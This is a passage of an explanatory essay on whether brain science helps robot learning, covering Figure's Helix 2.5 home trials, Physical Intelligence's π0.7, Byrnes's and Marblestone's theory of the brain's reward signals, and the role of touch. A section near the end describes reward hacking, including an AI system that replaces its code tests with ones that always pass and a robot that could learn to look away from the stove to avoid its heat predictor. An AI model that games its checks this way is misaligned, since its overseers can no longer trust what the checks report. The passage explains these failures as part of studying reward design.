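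It's also risky to extrapolate from so few cases. Robotics today looks more like vision with a million images, where borrowed structure helped, than vision with 300 million. Whether brain findings will matter for robots therefore depends partly on whether data about physical skill can become as plentiful as images.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's Helix 2.5, released on 17 September 2026, is the clearest test so far of whether more data can enable robots to work in unfamiliar places. Figure has built a dataset called Index from recordings of people's behaviour. To find out how much pretraining on Index helps a robot in a home it has never entered, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid do three chores there. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock (2026), called generalising to unseen places the holy grail of robotics and posted four hours of footage.

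Figure compared a policy that started from random weights and learned each chore from task data alone with one that was pretrained on Index and then learned from the same task data. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, 박정환 (2026) reproduces the counts and notes that Figure kept the architecture, training settings and test conditions the same for both.

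| Chore | A trial succeeds if | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | the basket holds all 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | the basket holds all four towels, folded | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | both pillows and both duvet corners lie at the head of the bed, with the duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
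| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text gives the lower total as 9%, but 35 out of 420 is 8.3%.)

Under the test's strict rules, staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without a fixed pattern, partial success earned no credit, and any intervention for safety counted as a failure. Each chore used one fixed version of the policy in all 30 homes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that no test chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data.

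In the result Figure calls "zero-shot", the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, but the chores weren't, since Figure had trained a separate policy for each one on data from other places. Even 1.9% of Index could be a lot of practice. At the reported rate of 35 minutes of new human experience per second, Index takes in about 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of that is more than 900 hours. The first Helix learned from about 500 hours of remote-controlled robot data in total, and Index now gathers that many hours of human experience in under fifteen minutes.

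The experiment also bears on the NeuroAI workshop group's objection to training networks from random weights. The policy that had only random weights and task data failed more than nine times in ten. But Helix 2.5 also began with random weights, without the vision-language model that Helix 02 had built on, and acquired a useful starting point for the task from recordings. This fits the group's belief that a good starting point matters a great deal, but in this case it didn't have to come from anything like genetic rules.

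It is harder to tell how much better this is than ordinary practice. Most teams start from a pretrained vision-language model, so a policy with no pretraining is a weak baseline. Comparing Index with that standard starting point, with everything else equal, would be a better measure of its advantage. The closest comparison is between Helix 2.5 and Helix 02. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 used half as much task data and, in unfamiliar homes, matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site where Figure had collected its training data. That is encouraging, but the two models differ in more than one way.

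### How far 56% is from useful

极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported two criticisms from competitors. Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the 183 failures. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoids, took the same numbers as proof that imitation learning does not generalise.

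Zhao's objection is the better one. If Helix 2.5 does about as well in unfamiliar homes as its predecessor did in familiar places, unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason it fails. The robot seems unreliable everywhere. Ensslen requires a system to work every time before he says it generalises, which makes it impossible to tell a robot that fails because a room is new from one that drops things in any room.

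Whole-task scores also make both the progress and the remaining distance look different from what they are. If a task has $n$ items and the robot succeeds or fails at each independently, a whole-task success rate $S$ implies a success rate per item of

$$p = S^{1/n}$$

With 14 toys, a 5% success rate on the whole task implies about 81% per toy, and 40% implies about 94%. Pretraining would then have cut the failure rate per toy from 19% to 6%, which is a big improvement but less striking than the eightfold rise in whole-task success. If a household wanted the whole room tidied on 95% of attempts, the robot would need to succeed with 99.6% of toys, so its failure rate per toy would have to fall by another factor of about 17. Real failures aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because one badly placed sofa can spoil several pickups, but the rough size of the gap is right.

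Sunday Robotics reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding single garments, or 99.1%. At that rate, four successes in a row would happen about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62% for four towels. Sunday's result suggests that imitation-trained robots can be very reliable at some kinds of folding. The two companies tested with different items under different rules, so these figures don't show which has the better robot.

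Figure expects more data to close the gap. It also trained models on four versions of Index, each twice the size of the last, while keeping the model size and task data fixed. The error in predicting the next action fell with every doubling, and a curve fitted to the three smaller runs predicted the largest one to within 0.54% of the total range. Figure calls this a scaling law for learning from humans. However, the curve describes prediction error, and nobody has yet shown how success in homes, the measure a buyer would care about, changes with each doubling. Figure has still made an initial commitment of $3.5 billion for computing, so Brooks's advice to count the total cost seems apt.

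### One model for many tasks and bodies

Figure still trained a separate policy for each chore. The American company Physical Intelligence tries to avoid this with π0.7, a model it published in April 2026. The model combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 860-million-parameter network that produces the movements by flow matching. It receives images from up to four cameras, with up to six frames of history from each, and outputs 50 steps of movement at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps before computing new ones.

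Its main novelty is its prompts. Imitation learning copies whatever is in the data, so engineers usually throw away clumsy or failed attempts. Ai and colleagues kept and labelled them. A prompt can include the task, the current step, the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake. It can also include a picture, generated by a separate model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. During training, the team randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the model could manage without them. When running the robot, they always prompt for quality 5 and no mistakes.

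For difficult tasks, they can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. Each step from noise towards a movement then follows

$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C) + \beta\left[\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C) - \nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C')\right]$$

where $C$ is the full prompt, $C'$ is the same prompt without the labels, and $\beta$ is between 1.3 and 2.2. The bracket measures what difference the labels make, so the second term pushes the movement further towards what distinguishes good attempts from average ones. The general idea came from image and video generators, which produce better results from more detailed prompts. Neuroscience had no part in it.

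Performance depended on the data's labels and variety as well as its amount. The team sorted its laundry demonstrations by quality and trained eight models, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the data, with and without labels. Adding lower-quality data kept improving the models trained with labels but could make those trained without labels worse. In another test, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

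The data included episodes that earlier models had produced while practising by reinforcement learning, a source Sutton would favour. π0.7 did worse without the robots' own attempts. Training on them enabled this single model to match specialist models that the company had trained separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

The shirt-folding experiment tested whether a skill could transfer to a different robot body. Physical Intelligence had collected its folding data on a small, light two-armed robot and had none from the UR5e, a pair of long, heavy industrial arms. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e with 80% success. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, achieved 80.6% on their first attempts with the same arms. People steering the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model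 grasped from directly above, which suits the longer arms. This is good evidence that an imitation-trained policy can do more than replay movements. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand, because the operators had to work through an awkward machine.

The model can make progress on a task that barely appears in its training data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a long search of that data, Ai and colleagues found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related material in a public dataset. When asked to do the task, the robot made a reasonable attempt after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). The team then trained a higher-level policy on those spoken instructions, without any new demonstrations of movement,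 and the robot could do the task by itself about as well as with a coach.

They acknowledge that success often exceeds 90% on familiar tasks but drops to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones, and that with so much data they can't always tell which tasks are which. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining what was already learned. That view is reasonable for a company that wants useful robots, but it leaves open whether the model could cope with something truly new.

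### Difficult tasks and human video

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence took on Moravec's observation directly. It reported that it had fine-tuned an earlier model to do a series of very difficult manipulation tasks, which it called the Robot Olympics. The roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed the tasks, so the company hadn't simply picked what its robots were good at. They included making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt inside out and getting through a door. Each task needed its own fine-tuning. By April, π0.7 came close to the fine-tuned models on those three tasks without any fine-tuning. This progress took four months and involved the kind of skill that should be hardest according to Moravec's argument.

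In its other December result, the company added human video to a robot model's training data. The researchers treated a person as one more kind of robot, tracking the hands in three dimensions and training the model to predict where they would go. They also added written descriptions of each step. They then tested the robot on things that only the videos showed. In one case, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, while the videos showed people sorting eggs by colour. Adding human video nearly doubled performance in such tests, but it helped little unless the model had already learned from a wide variety of robots, scenes and tasks.

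Other companies rely more on video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned from first-person human video, with no robot demonstrations, to walk through cluttered homes in response to spoken requests. Praxis-1, which the video-generation company Runway presented in October 2026, learns mostly from third-person video, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026). If that approach works well, the supply of training data becomes very large, since most existing video is third-person.

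According to 极客公园, OpenAI's GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect. It is not especially fast or steady at controlling a robot, but it can attempt a task it wasn't trained for and correct itself after seeing the result. If general models keep improving at this, they could make robot-specific models such as today's VLAs obsolete along with the brain-inspired alternatives, in line with the bitter lesson.

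### What robots have overtaken

Robots now handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar homes and can recover from some of their errors. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes Helix 2.5 missing a toy, changing its angle and trying again. The workshop group's claim that AI cannot interact with the physical world, which appeared in the same month as π0.7, is therefore no longer true without qualification.

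The group's complaints about reliability and about adapting to new conditions without engineers still apply. Helix 2.5 took over five minutes to fold four towels. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October, but those developers still upload data and fine-tune a model for their own application. None of these results offers the safety guarantees that the group wanted from layered control.

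The group's omelette test also remains unmet. Figure's chores allow for mistakes, because a robot that drops a toy or crumples a towel can start again. π0.7 slices courgettes and peels vegetables, tasks that are harder to undo, but no one has yet demonstrated a robot separating a yolk in an unfamiliar kitchen.

It is hard to be more exact because each company uses its own test. Figure counts only complete chores, Physical Intelligence often reports the share of a task completed, and Sunday Robotics counts single garments. Shared leaderboards exist in simulation. On one, RoboDojo, the top entry in December 2026 was a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI, ahead of entries from NVIDIA and OpenAI. Its average success rate was 36.05%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). That is well below the rates companies announce, though the tasks are different. Until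 rival robots do the same chores in the same real homes, nobody can say how much of a reported gain comes from the method and how much from the choice of test.

### Whether learning from human video is learning from brains

One objection to counting this against neuroscience is that a robot trained on Figure's recordings still seems to benefit from brains. The people in the recordings know how to fold towels because their brains learned it.

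It gets the benefit of what brains have learned, which is different from how they learn. Write $F$ for the procedure by which a person's brain turns a lifetime of experience $E$ into skill:

$$\pi_{\text{human}} = F(E)$$

A video of someone making a bed contains samples of behavior from $\pi_{\text{human}}$, and imitation learning can fit a policy to them without any information about $F$. The video isn't a finding about brains, so learning from it doesn't count as transfer. If it did, every language model would also count as transfer from neuroscience, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

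Still, the objection limits what the robot results can prove. They show that engineers can give robots a good deal of physical skill without understanding the brain, as long as millions of people already have the skill and are willing to be filmed. That doesn't establish that a general method could have found the same skills from scratch. By Sutton's own standard, a robot trained on recorded human behaviour is closer to containing what people have discovered than to discovering things as people do.

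Video also doesn't record how hard a hand pressed, a gap that Brooks considers serious, and it mostly shows people who are already competent. Recordings of beginners practising might carry some trace of $F$, since they show errors followed by corrections, and a large enough model might learn something from them about how people improve. But a video of an expert folding a towel shows almost nothing about the expert's early attempts. A robot that meets a material nobody has filmed has to rely on whatever learning procedure its engineers gave it.

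## The case that the brain's reward signals are the part to copy

A robot with nobody to imitate can still learn by trial and error, but only if some signal marks its attempts as good or bad. Adam Marblestone, who worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, thinks these signals are what AI researchers should take from the brain. In an essay for Asterisk, he divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two, using general methods that owe little to neuroscience, as the bitter lesson would predict, but have hardly explored training signals. He calls the prospect of learning about them from the brain the "sweet lesson".

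Most AI training uses simple signals. For example, a robot that learns by imitation can be trained to fold towels or make a bed with the same formula, applied to different recordings. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone suggested to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evolution built many separate signals for different parts of the brain, and that they switch on at different stages of development. Survival and reproduction come too late for an animal to learn from them, so evolution added intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration. A young beaver might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, and a young squirrel might be drawn to acorns, even if their brains learn in much the same way.

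The theory behind the essay comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. Marblestone hopes that the brain's signals will help explain how people learn so much from so little. Byrnes has said that he doesn't attribute people's greater abilities to their reward functions, and he is mainly interested in the goals a machine ends up with. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he warns that the wrong reward function would produce a machine that is indifferent to human welfare. He also thinks nobody has yet invented the brain's learning method, though he expects it to be fairly simple. The case for copying reward signals to make robots more skilful therefore rests mostly on Marblestone's argument.

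### What learns and what steers

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch", meaning their outputs are no more useful than chance until experience has shaped them, and parts that don't. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, revised in January 2026, he estimates that the parts that learn from scratch make up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. (*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports an earlier estimate of 96%.) These parts include the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep structure involved in choosing actions. Genes still specify how these regions learn and how they connect to one another, so the regions aren't blank slates.

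The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, with parts of the neighbouring pallidum. It works from birth, running reflexes and basic drives and sending the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. It can change with experience, but only in narrow ways. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it wins. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number without learning anything general.

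The steering subsystem also has its own senses. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, responds to simple visual patterns such as faces and sudden movement. Byrnes thinks evolution had to provide this in addition to the visual cortex. If the cortex learns from scratch, no one can predict which of its neurons will come to represent a face, so genes have to connect reflexes to a crude detector that is already in place at birth instead of to those neurons.

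### From a flinch to a word

However, people react to many things that no crude detector could pick up, such as a warning that there is a spider behind them. Byrnes proposes an explanation in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), and Marblestone discussed much the same example with Patel.

Suppose something small and dark scuttles towards a child's arm. An innate circuit detects the movement and triggers an unpleasant flinch. The circuit can wrongly respond to a harmless centipede or miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.

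Meanwhile, the child's cortex is building a model of the world, with patterns of activity that stand for spiders, webs and the cellar. A separate group of neurons, which Byrnes places mainly in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum, receives these patterns as input and learns to predict the flinch a fraction of a second before it happens. In its simplest form, such a predictor computes

$$p_t = \sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t}, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,g_t\,(s_{t+\delta} - p_t)\,x_{i,t}$$

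where $x_{i,t}$ is the activity of concept $i$, $w_i$ is the weight the predictor gives it, and $s_{t+\delta}$ is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it doesn't. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each correction, and $g_t$ switches learning on or off. If the child flinches at spiders in the cellar but visits the cellar many more times without seeing one, the weight on "cellar" falls towards zero and the weight on "spider" rises towards one.

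Without the switch $g_t$, a child who was daydreaming about a pop star when the spider appeared might learn to flinch at pop stars. Byrnes proposes that the innate circuit first forces attention onto the spider, and that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing.

When somebody says "there's a spider on your back", the word "spider" activates the concept, which activates the predictor. The predictor's output goes back to the steering subsystem and sets off the reaction, even though no innate circuit has detected anything. Patel objected that the brain was never trained on spoken warnings. Marblestone replied that it didn't need to be, because the predictor takes its input from the world model, where the word and the sight of the animal already share a concept.

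Ordinary reinforcement learning would not reliably produce a lasting fear of spiders that are nearby but out of sight. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes imagines a learner whose only penalty comes from seeing a spider. It may fear unseen spiders for a while, because the two situations are similar, but it gets no penalty for them and eventually learns the difference. It can then avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. With a learned predictor, knowing that a spider is nearby produces a real penalty, so the fear lasts.

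In this arrangement, a prediction can trigger the response it predicts, so a false alarm could confirm itself forever without some correction. Byrnes says innate circuits can overrule the predictor when nothing happens for long enough, and the resulting error retrains it. He thinks this is why someone who is afraid of heights can stand on a ladder until the fear goes away.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and suspects that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, for responses such as crying, goosebumps and laughter. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine safety with a hint of danger. A predictor trained on those moments could later respond to a joke. Marblestone explains shame in a similar way. Humans evolved before there were podcasts or eminent scientists, but he can still feel ashamed of making a mistake on a podcast that an eminent scientist might hear.

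Byrnes describes the division of the brain and the basic predictor as "rock-solid in my mind", but the specific circuits he proposes for social instincts as much more speculative. Marblestone called the whole theory very speculative and said it was hard to know what the next experiment should be.

### The same arrangement in a robot

Engineers already use a simple version, called Pavlovian control after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. As *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) explains, a Pavlovian controller makes a fixed response either when an event happens or when a learned prediction of the event rises above a threshold. The paper credits the idea partly to a 2014 article by Joseph Modayil and Richard Sutton. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta for Real-World Predictive Knowledge Architectures* (2019) gives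 the example of a robot arm that, without predictions, can react to a collision only after it has hit something.

*Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control* (2023) tested this on a robot steered by a person or a program. The system started without training and learned during each trial to predict contact with objects in the workspace. When the prediction passed a threshold, the system sent a warning, which the human participant heard as a sound. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines responses to cues with learning from the results of actions. These designs draw at least as much on the psychology of conditioning as on knowledge of the hypothalamus, so they are weak evidence that findings about brain anatomy can help robots.

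A predictor that receives only contact and position readings can't react to a spoken warning. Byrnes's version needs a world model, and a humanoid running a VLA already has something like one in its vision-language model. Engineers could leave that model unchanged and train small predictors on its internal activity, each learning to anticipate one hand-built signal. A household robot might start with four of these predictors.

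| Hand-built signal | Fixed response | Data for the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A fingertip gets too hot | Pull the hand back | Images and speech from the preceding seconds, with warm objects that engineers set out on purpose because real burns are rare |
| An object slides in the grip | Tighten the grip | Ordinary work, which includes plenty of slips |
| The body tilts too far | Step or crouch | Simulated falls, plus real images of wet and cluttered floors |
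| The robot touches a person unexpectedly | Stop | Staged light contacts, since real collisions are too dangerous |

A robot would have no use for some of the brain's signals, such as thirst, and would need others for things like battery charge and motor temperature.

The data would be cheap in one respect, because the sensors label it. Whenever an object slips, the robot can mark the preceding seconds as leading to a slip, without help from a person. A robot that makes 1,000 grasps a day and drops or nearly drops one object in 50 would collect 20 examples a day. If it fell once a month, though, it would collect only 12 falls a year, and even a fleet of 100 robots would collect just 1,200. (These rates are illustrative.)

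Predicting rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose one grasp in 1,000 would burn a robot's hand, and the predictor catches 90% of these but also reacts to 2% of safe grasps. It will raise about 22 false alarms for every burn it prevents. A robot that snatched its hand away each time would be useless in a kitchen. It would do better to slow down and check the temperature when it predicts heat, and pull back only when it feels heat.

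Engineers can also use a language model, an option evolution lacked. Byrnes's predictors exist because the brain's concepts come without labels. A language model has learned from text that pans fresh from the oven are hot, and a robot can query it. For common household dangers, that may work as well as a trained predictor and take far less effort. Predictors would be more useful for facts about a particular robot that nobody has written down, such as which glasses tend to slip through its worn left gripper.

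### What the cell types show

The most striking evidence for the division comes from mouse brains. Researchers have recently used the genes active in individual cells to map cell types across the whole brain. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the greatest variety isn't in the cortex or the cerebellum, which have the most neurons. It is in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. They describe the relationship between the number of neurons $N$ and the number of cell types $T$ as a power law:

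$$T \propto N^{\beta}$$

In the learning regions $\beta$ is below 1, and in the steering regions it is above 1. With made-up exponents, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many types if $\beta$ were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2. The cortex seems to grow by repeating the same parts, while the hypothalamus and brainstem seem to add new ones.

Marblestone's explanation is that an innate circuit needs neurons that connect to the right partners without any learning. They most likely do this through distinctive surface proteins, which make them distinct cell types. A general learning network needs fewer distinct cell types, because learning from experience sets its connections.

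The cell counts fit the theory, but they would also fit a brainstem that runs hundreds of reflexes and teaches the cortex very little. Chen and Macosko's own example is swallowing, which needs specialised circuits to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing but isn't a reward. Their paper also isn't an independent endorsement of Byrnes, since they thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing.

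Other experiments are more directly about motivation. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions can cause thirst, itching, nausea or something like loneliness. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019), which doesn't rely on Byrnes's theory, also describes the hypothalamus as activating the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in trial-and-error learning, and the amygdala as linking other cues to those primary signals. This account is close to the spider story but covers far fewer responses than Byrnes proposes.

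There is also evidence for multiple training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the tutor's song or further from it. These error signals are strong when the bird practises alone and subside when it sings to a mate. So at least one animal has a training signal that depends on a learned memory and on the social situation. The idea that people have hundreds of predictors for responses such as shame and laughter is still conjecture.

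### Does the cortex really start from scratch?

Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to reject the idea that the cortex starts out useless, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the mind. He expects the same of anyone who compares evolution to pretraining, a view that Zador and his colleagues come close to with their argument about innate wiring. He also names supporters, among them the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, but finds it hard to say where the field stands because few neuroscientists have asked the question in his terms.

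The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is under a fifth of a bit per granule cell even if the genome described nothing else. Byrnes infers from this that the fine wiring is partly random, so later stages have to learn what the mixed signals mean. His inference is plausible for individual connections, but a short set of genetic rules could still lay out a useful pattern on a larger scale, as Zador's group proposes.

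Studies of newborns could settle more, but they are hard to interpret. Byrnes cites a 2023 review that concluded that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, head or limb movements at birth. He also notes that two respected books repeated the claim that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, though researchers have disputed it for decades. Even a real newborn skill might come from the brainstem, or from learning in the womb.

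He is confident mainly because he keeps finding satisfying explanations of brain and behaviour that fit his assumptions. This is weak support, and Aimone's complaint about pet theories applies to it, because a framework with hundreds of possible innate signals allows many explanations that merely sound right.

Robot builders can ignore much of this dispute, because the design would work the same way even if the human cortex had plenty of innate structure. A VLA's network is already trained when the predictors are added, but its concepts are still unlabelled patterns of activity.

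More importantly, nobody seems to have built a robot like this at scale. The published Pavlovian controllers are small, and the robots that can fold towels and make beds in unfamiliar homes learned mainly by imitation. So Marblestone's claim that better training signals would let a machine learn from less data has not been seriously tested in a humanoid.

### Signals that learners exploit

Hand-built rewards often lead to behavior their designers didn't intend. In a well-known case mentioned by Chen and Macosko, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting power-ups because this scored more points than finishing the race. Byrnes gives the example of a program that is rewarded when its code passes tests and learns to replace the tests with ones that always pass. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

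A reward can also go wrong without any loophole. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each plate it puts away and loses 5 for each one it drops. If it drops a fraction $q$ of the plates, its average score per plate is

$$(1-q) - 5q = 1 - 6q$$

This is negative whenever $q$ is above one in six. A beginner that drops one plate in five would score best by leaving the plates alone, so it would never get the practice it needs. With dozens of signals, engineers would have to get dozens of such trade-offs right.

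Learned predictors create another risk if their output counts towards the reward. A robot that loses points whenever its heat predictor fires could learn to point its cameras away from the stove. This is the closed-eyes problem again, because the predictor can respond only to what the world model represents.

Chen and Macosko suggest that animals are partly protected by having many drives that oppose one another, so no single drive dominates. They argue that AI systems have nothing as elaborate. Yet the same paper lists sugar, addictive drugs and social media as things that exploit people's innate rewards. These reward signals evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and they still fail when the environment changes.

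Byrnes accepts that the problem is unsolved and wants researchers to create a field of reward function design. He complains that reinforcement learning textbooks have much on how to maximise a reward but very little on what the reward should be. He says neuroscientists interested in AI have likewise concentrated on how the brain learns and neglected the hypothalamus and brainstem.

One of Byrnes's proposals is to base rewards partly on what a learner is thinking. Most current reward functions, which he calls "behaviorist", depend only on visible behaviour and its results. They can't distinguish a machine that behaves well from one that has learned not to get caught. He thinks human social instincts use information about thoughts, through learned predictors, and show that a learner can care about others for more than what it gains from them. Rewards for curiosity, which some AI researchers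 already use, also depend on the learner's internal state.

Another idea is to stop rewards from reshaping a machine's motives after a certain point, before it has learned to exploit every flaw in them. Byrnes thinks a simple cut-off would be too crude and would make the machine's final motives depend heavily on the order of its early experiences. He offers these ideas as ways to think about the problem and doesn't claim that any of them solves it. Marblestone expects that finding the brain's own solutions would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

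Robot builders could adopt part of the idea sooner by using learned predictors only to trigger fixed protective responses, and leaving them out of the reward. If a robot slowed down near a hot pan but earned no reward for it, training would be much less likely to teach it to fool its own heat predictor. The robot would still need another way to learn to cook.

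## The case that learning cannot be separated from the body

Many of the brain's drives, such as thirst, make sense only in a particular kind of body. Some researchers think learning in general is tied to the body in the same way. On this view, a finding about how animals learn may not hold for a machine that lacks an animal's senses, muscles and delays.

Delays are a simple example. A signal from a person's hand takes tens of milliseconds to reach the brain, and the correction takes about as long to get back. If the whole loop takes 100 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres before any correction arrives, so the brain has to predict where the hand will be. Helix 02's balance controller sends a command every millisecond, and the same hand would move only one millimetre in that time. The controller may therefore gain little from copying the brain's predictions,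 although they could still help the robot's slower networks.

### Bodies that do part of the work

Fellous and colleagues associate efficiency and flexibility with co-design, which means designing the body and controller together so that each can rely on the other. They also point out that some of an animal's quickest responses to a disturbance are purely mechanical, as when a springy leg absorbs a bump without any signal from the nerves.

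Human walking relies heavily on tendons that act as springs. Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* explains that these tendons store energy in one step and return it in the next, with the Achilles tendon storing the most. Mechanical walkers with no motors or computers can walk down a gentle slope. Most humanoid robots instead have stiff legs and powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot starts to tip. A person learning to walk is partly learning to use springs, so findings about how people do it may be of little use for a robot without them.

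Engineers can imitate some of this in software. According to a comment below the essay, apparently from someone at Agility Robotics, early versions of the company's Digit robot had fibreglass springs, but its engineers can now produce springiness with motors. This may reproduce a tendon's behaviour but save less energy.

The fly's motion vision depends on its body in a different way. In a model that biologists have used since the 1950s, the fly compares the light reaching two neighbouring points of its eye, $A$ and $B$, after delaying one of the signals by a short time $\tau$:

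$$R(t) = A(t-\tau)\,B(t) - A(t)\,B(t-\tau)$$

If a bright spot passes $A$ and reaches $B$ exactly $\tau$ later, the two signals in the first term coincide and the response is strong. A spot going the other way makes the response negative. If the points are an angle $\Delta\varphi$ apart, the detector responds best to a spot moving at about $\Delta\varphi/\tau$. A fruit fly's eye has facets roughly 5 degrees apart, so a delay of 50 milliseconds would suit motion of 100 degrees a second. In a camera with pixels 0.05 degrees apart, the same circuit would be tuned to 1 degree a second, which is useless for a fast-turning robot. (The delay and the pixel spacing are illustrative.)

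Flies also move in a way that makes the circuit more useful. They turn in quick jerks and hold their gaze steady between turns, when nearby objects sweep past faster than distant ones. In the early 1990s, Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a wheeled robot with electronic versions of these detectors. It moved in straight runs separated by turns and could steer round obstacles. The finding transferred, but the engineers had to copy some of how the fly moves as well as its circuit.

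Human grip depends on the skin. Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated in 1979 that a fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. Some of these respond to the tiny vibrations an object makes when it begins to slip, so a person can hold a glass only slightly more tightly than necessary. A robot without this sense has to squeeze harder or watch the object closely.

### Brooks's argument about touch

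Brooks argues that today's humanoids won't become dexterous by watching people. He starts from the industry's promise of a robot that can do any manual job without anyone rearranging the work. Such a robot needs hands about as good as a person's. He notes that Figure and Tesla planned to train those hands on video, which records how fingers move but not what they feel.

The companies had reason to hope that this would work, because networks had learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data, with little hand-built knowledge. But Brooks says engineers had always prepared the data first. Speech systems typically receive sound cut into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques that grew out of telephone engineering. Image networks receive a grid of pixels, and language models receive text that another program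 has divided into tokens. In each case people already knew how to record the signal so that others could hear, see or read it, but they have no comparable technology for storing a touch and playing it back.

This history is a fairly weak premise. Careful preparation helped in those three cases, but engineers later managed with less of it. Vision transformers, for example, dropped most of convolution. Touch might also need less preparation than Brooks expects.

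His evidence that touch matters is more direct. He reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors of four kinds, and that biologists have found fifteen families of neurons involved in touch. He also describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long, even though she can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

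The videos show how someone who learned with touch copes just after losing it. As one reader objected, that doesn't rule out a machine learning the same task from other inputs. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody could reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object. The bag is a better argument than the match because people with numb hands can partly compensate by looking more carefully, but not when they can't see what they're handling.

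Brooks also thinks companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. The robots' policies react to current sensor readings, whereas people often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He makes this argument more tentatively, drawing partly on his own experience.

### What robots have managed without touch

Brooks had endorsed his colleague Holson's Robot Olympics tasks as a test of dexterity. Within months, a Physical Intelligence robot had done 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson had expected tasks like inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing, but the robot had none. Its model could judge force from the images from its wrist cameras, which were close enough to show its rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread. Holson said he had "wildly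 underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do.

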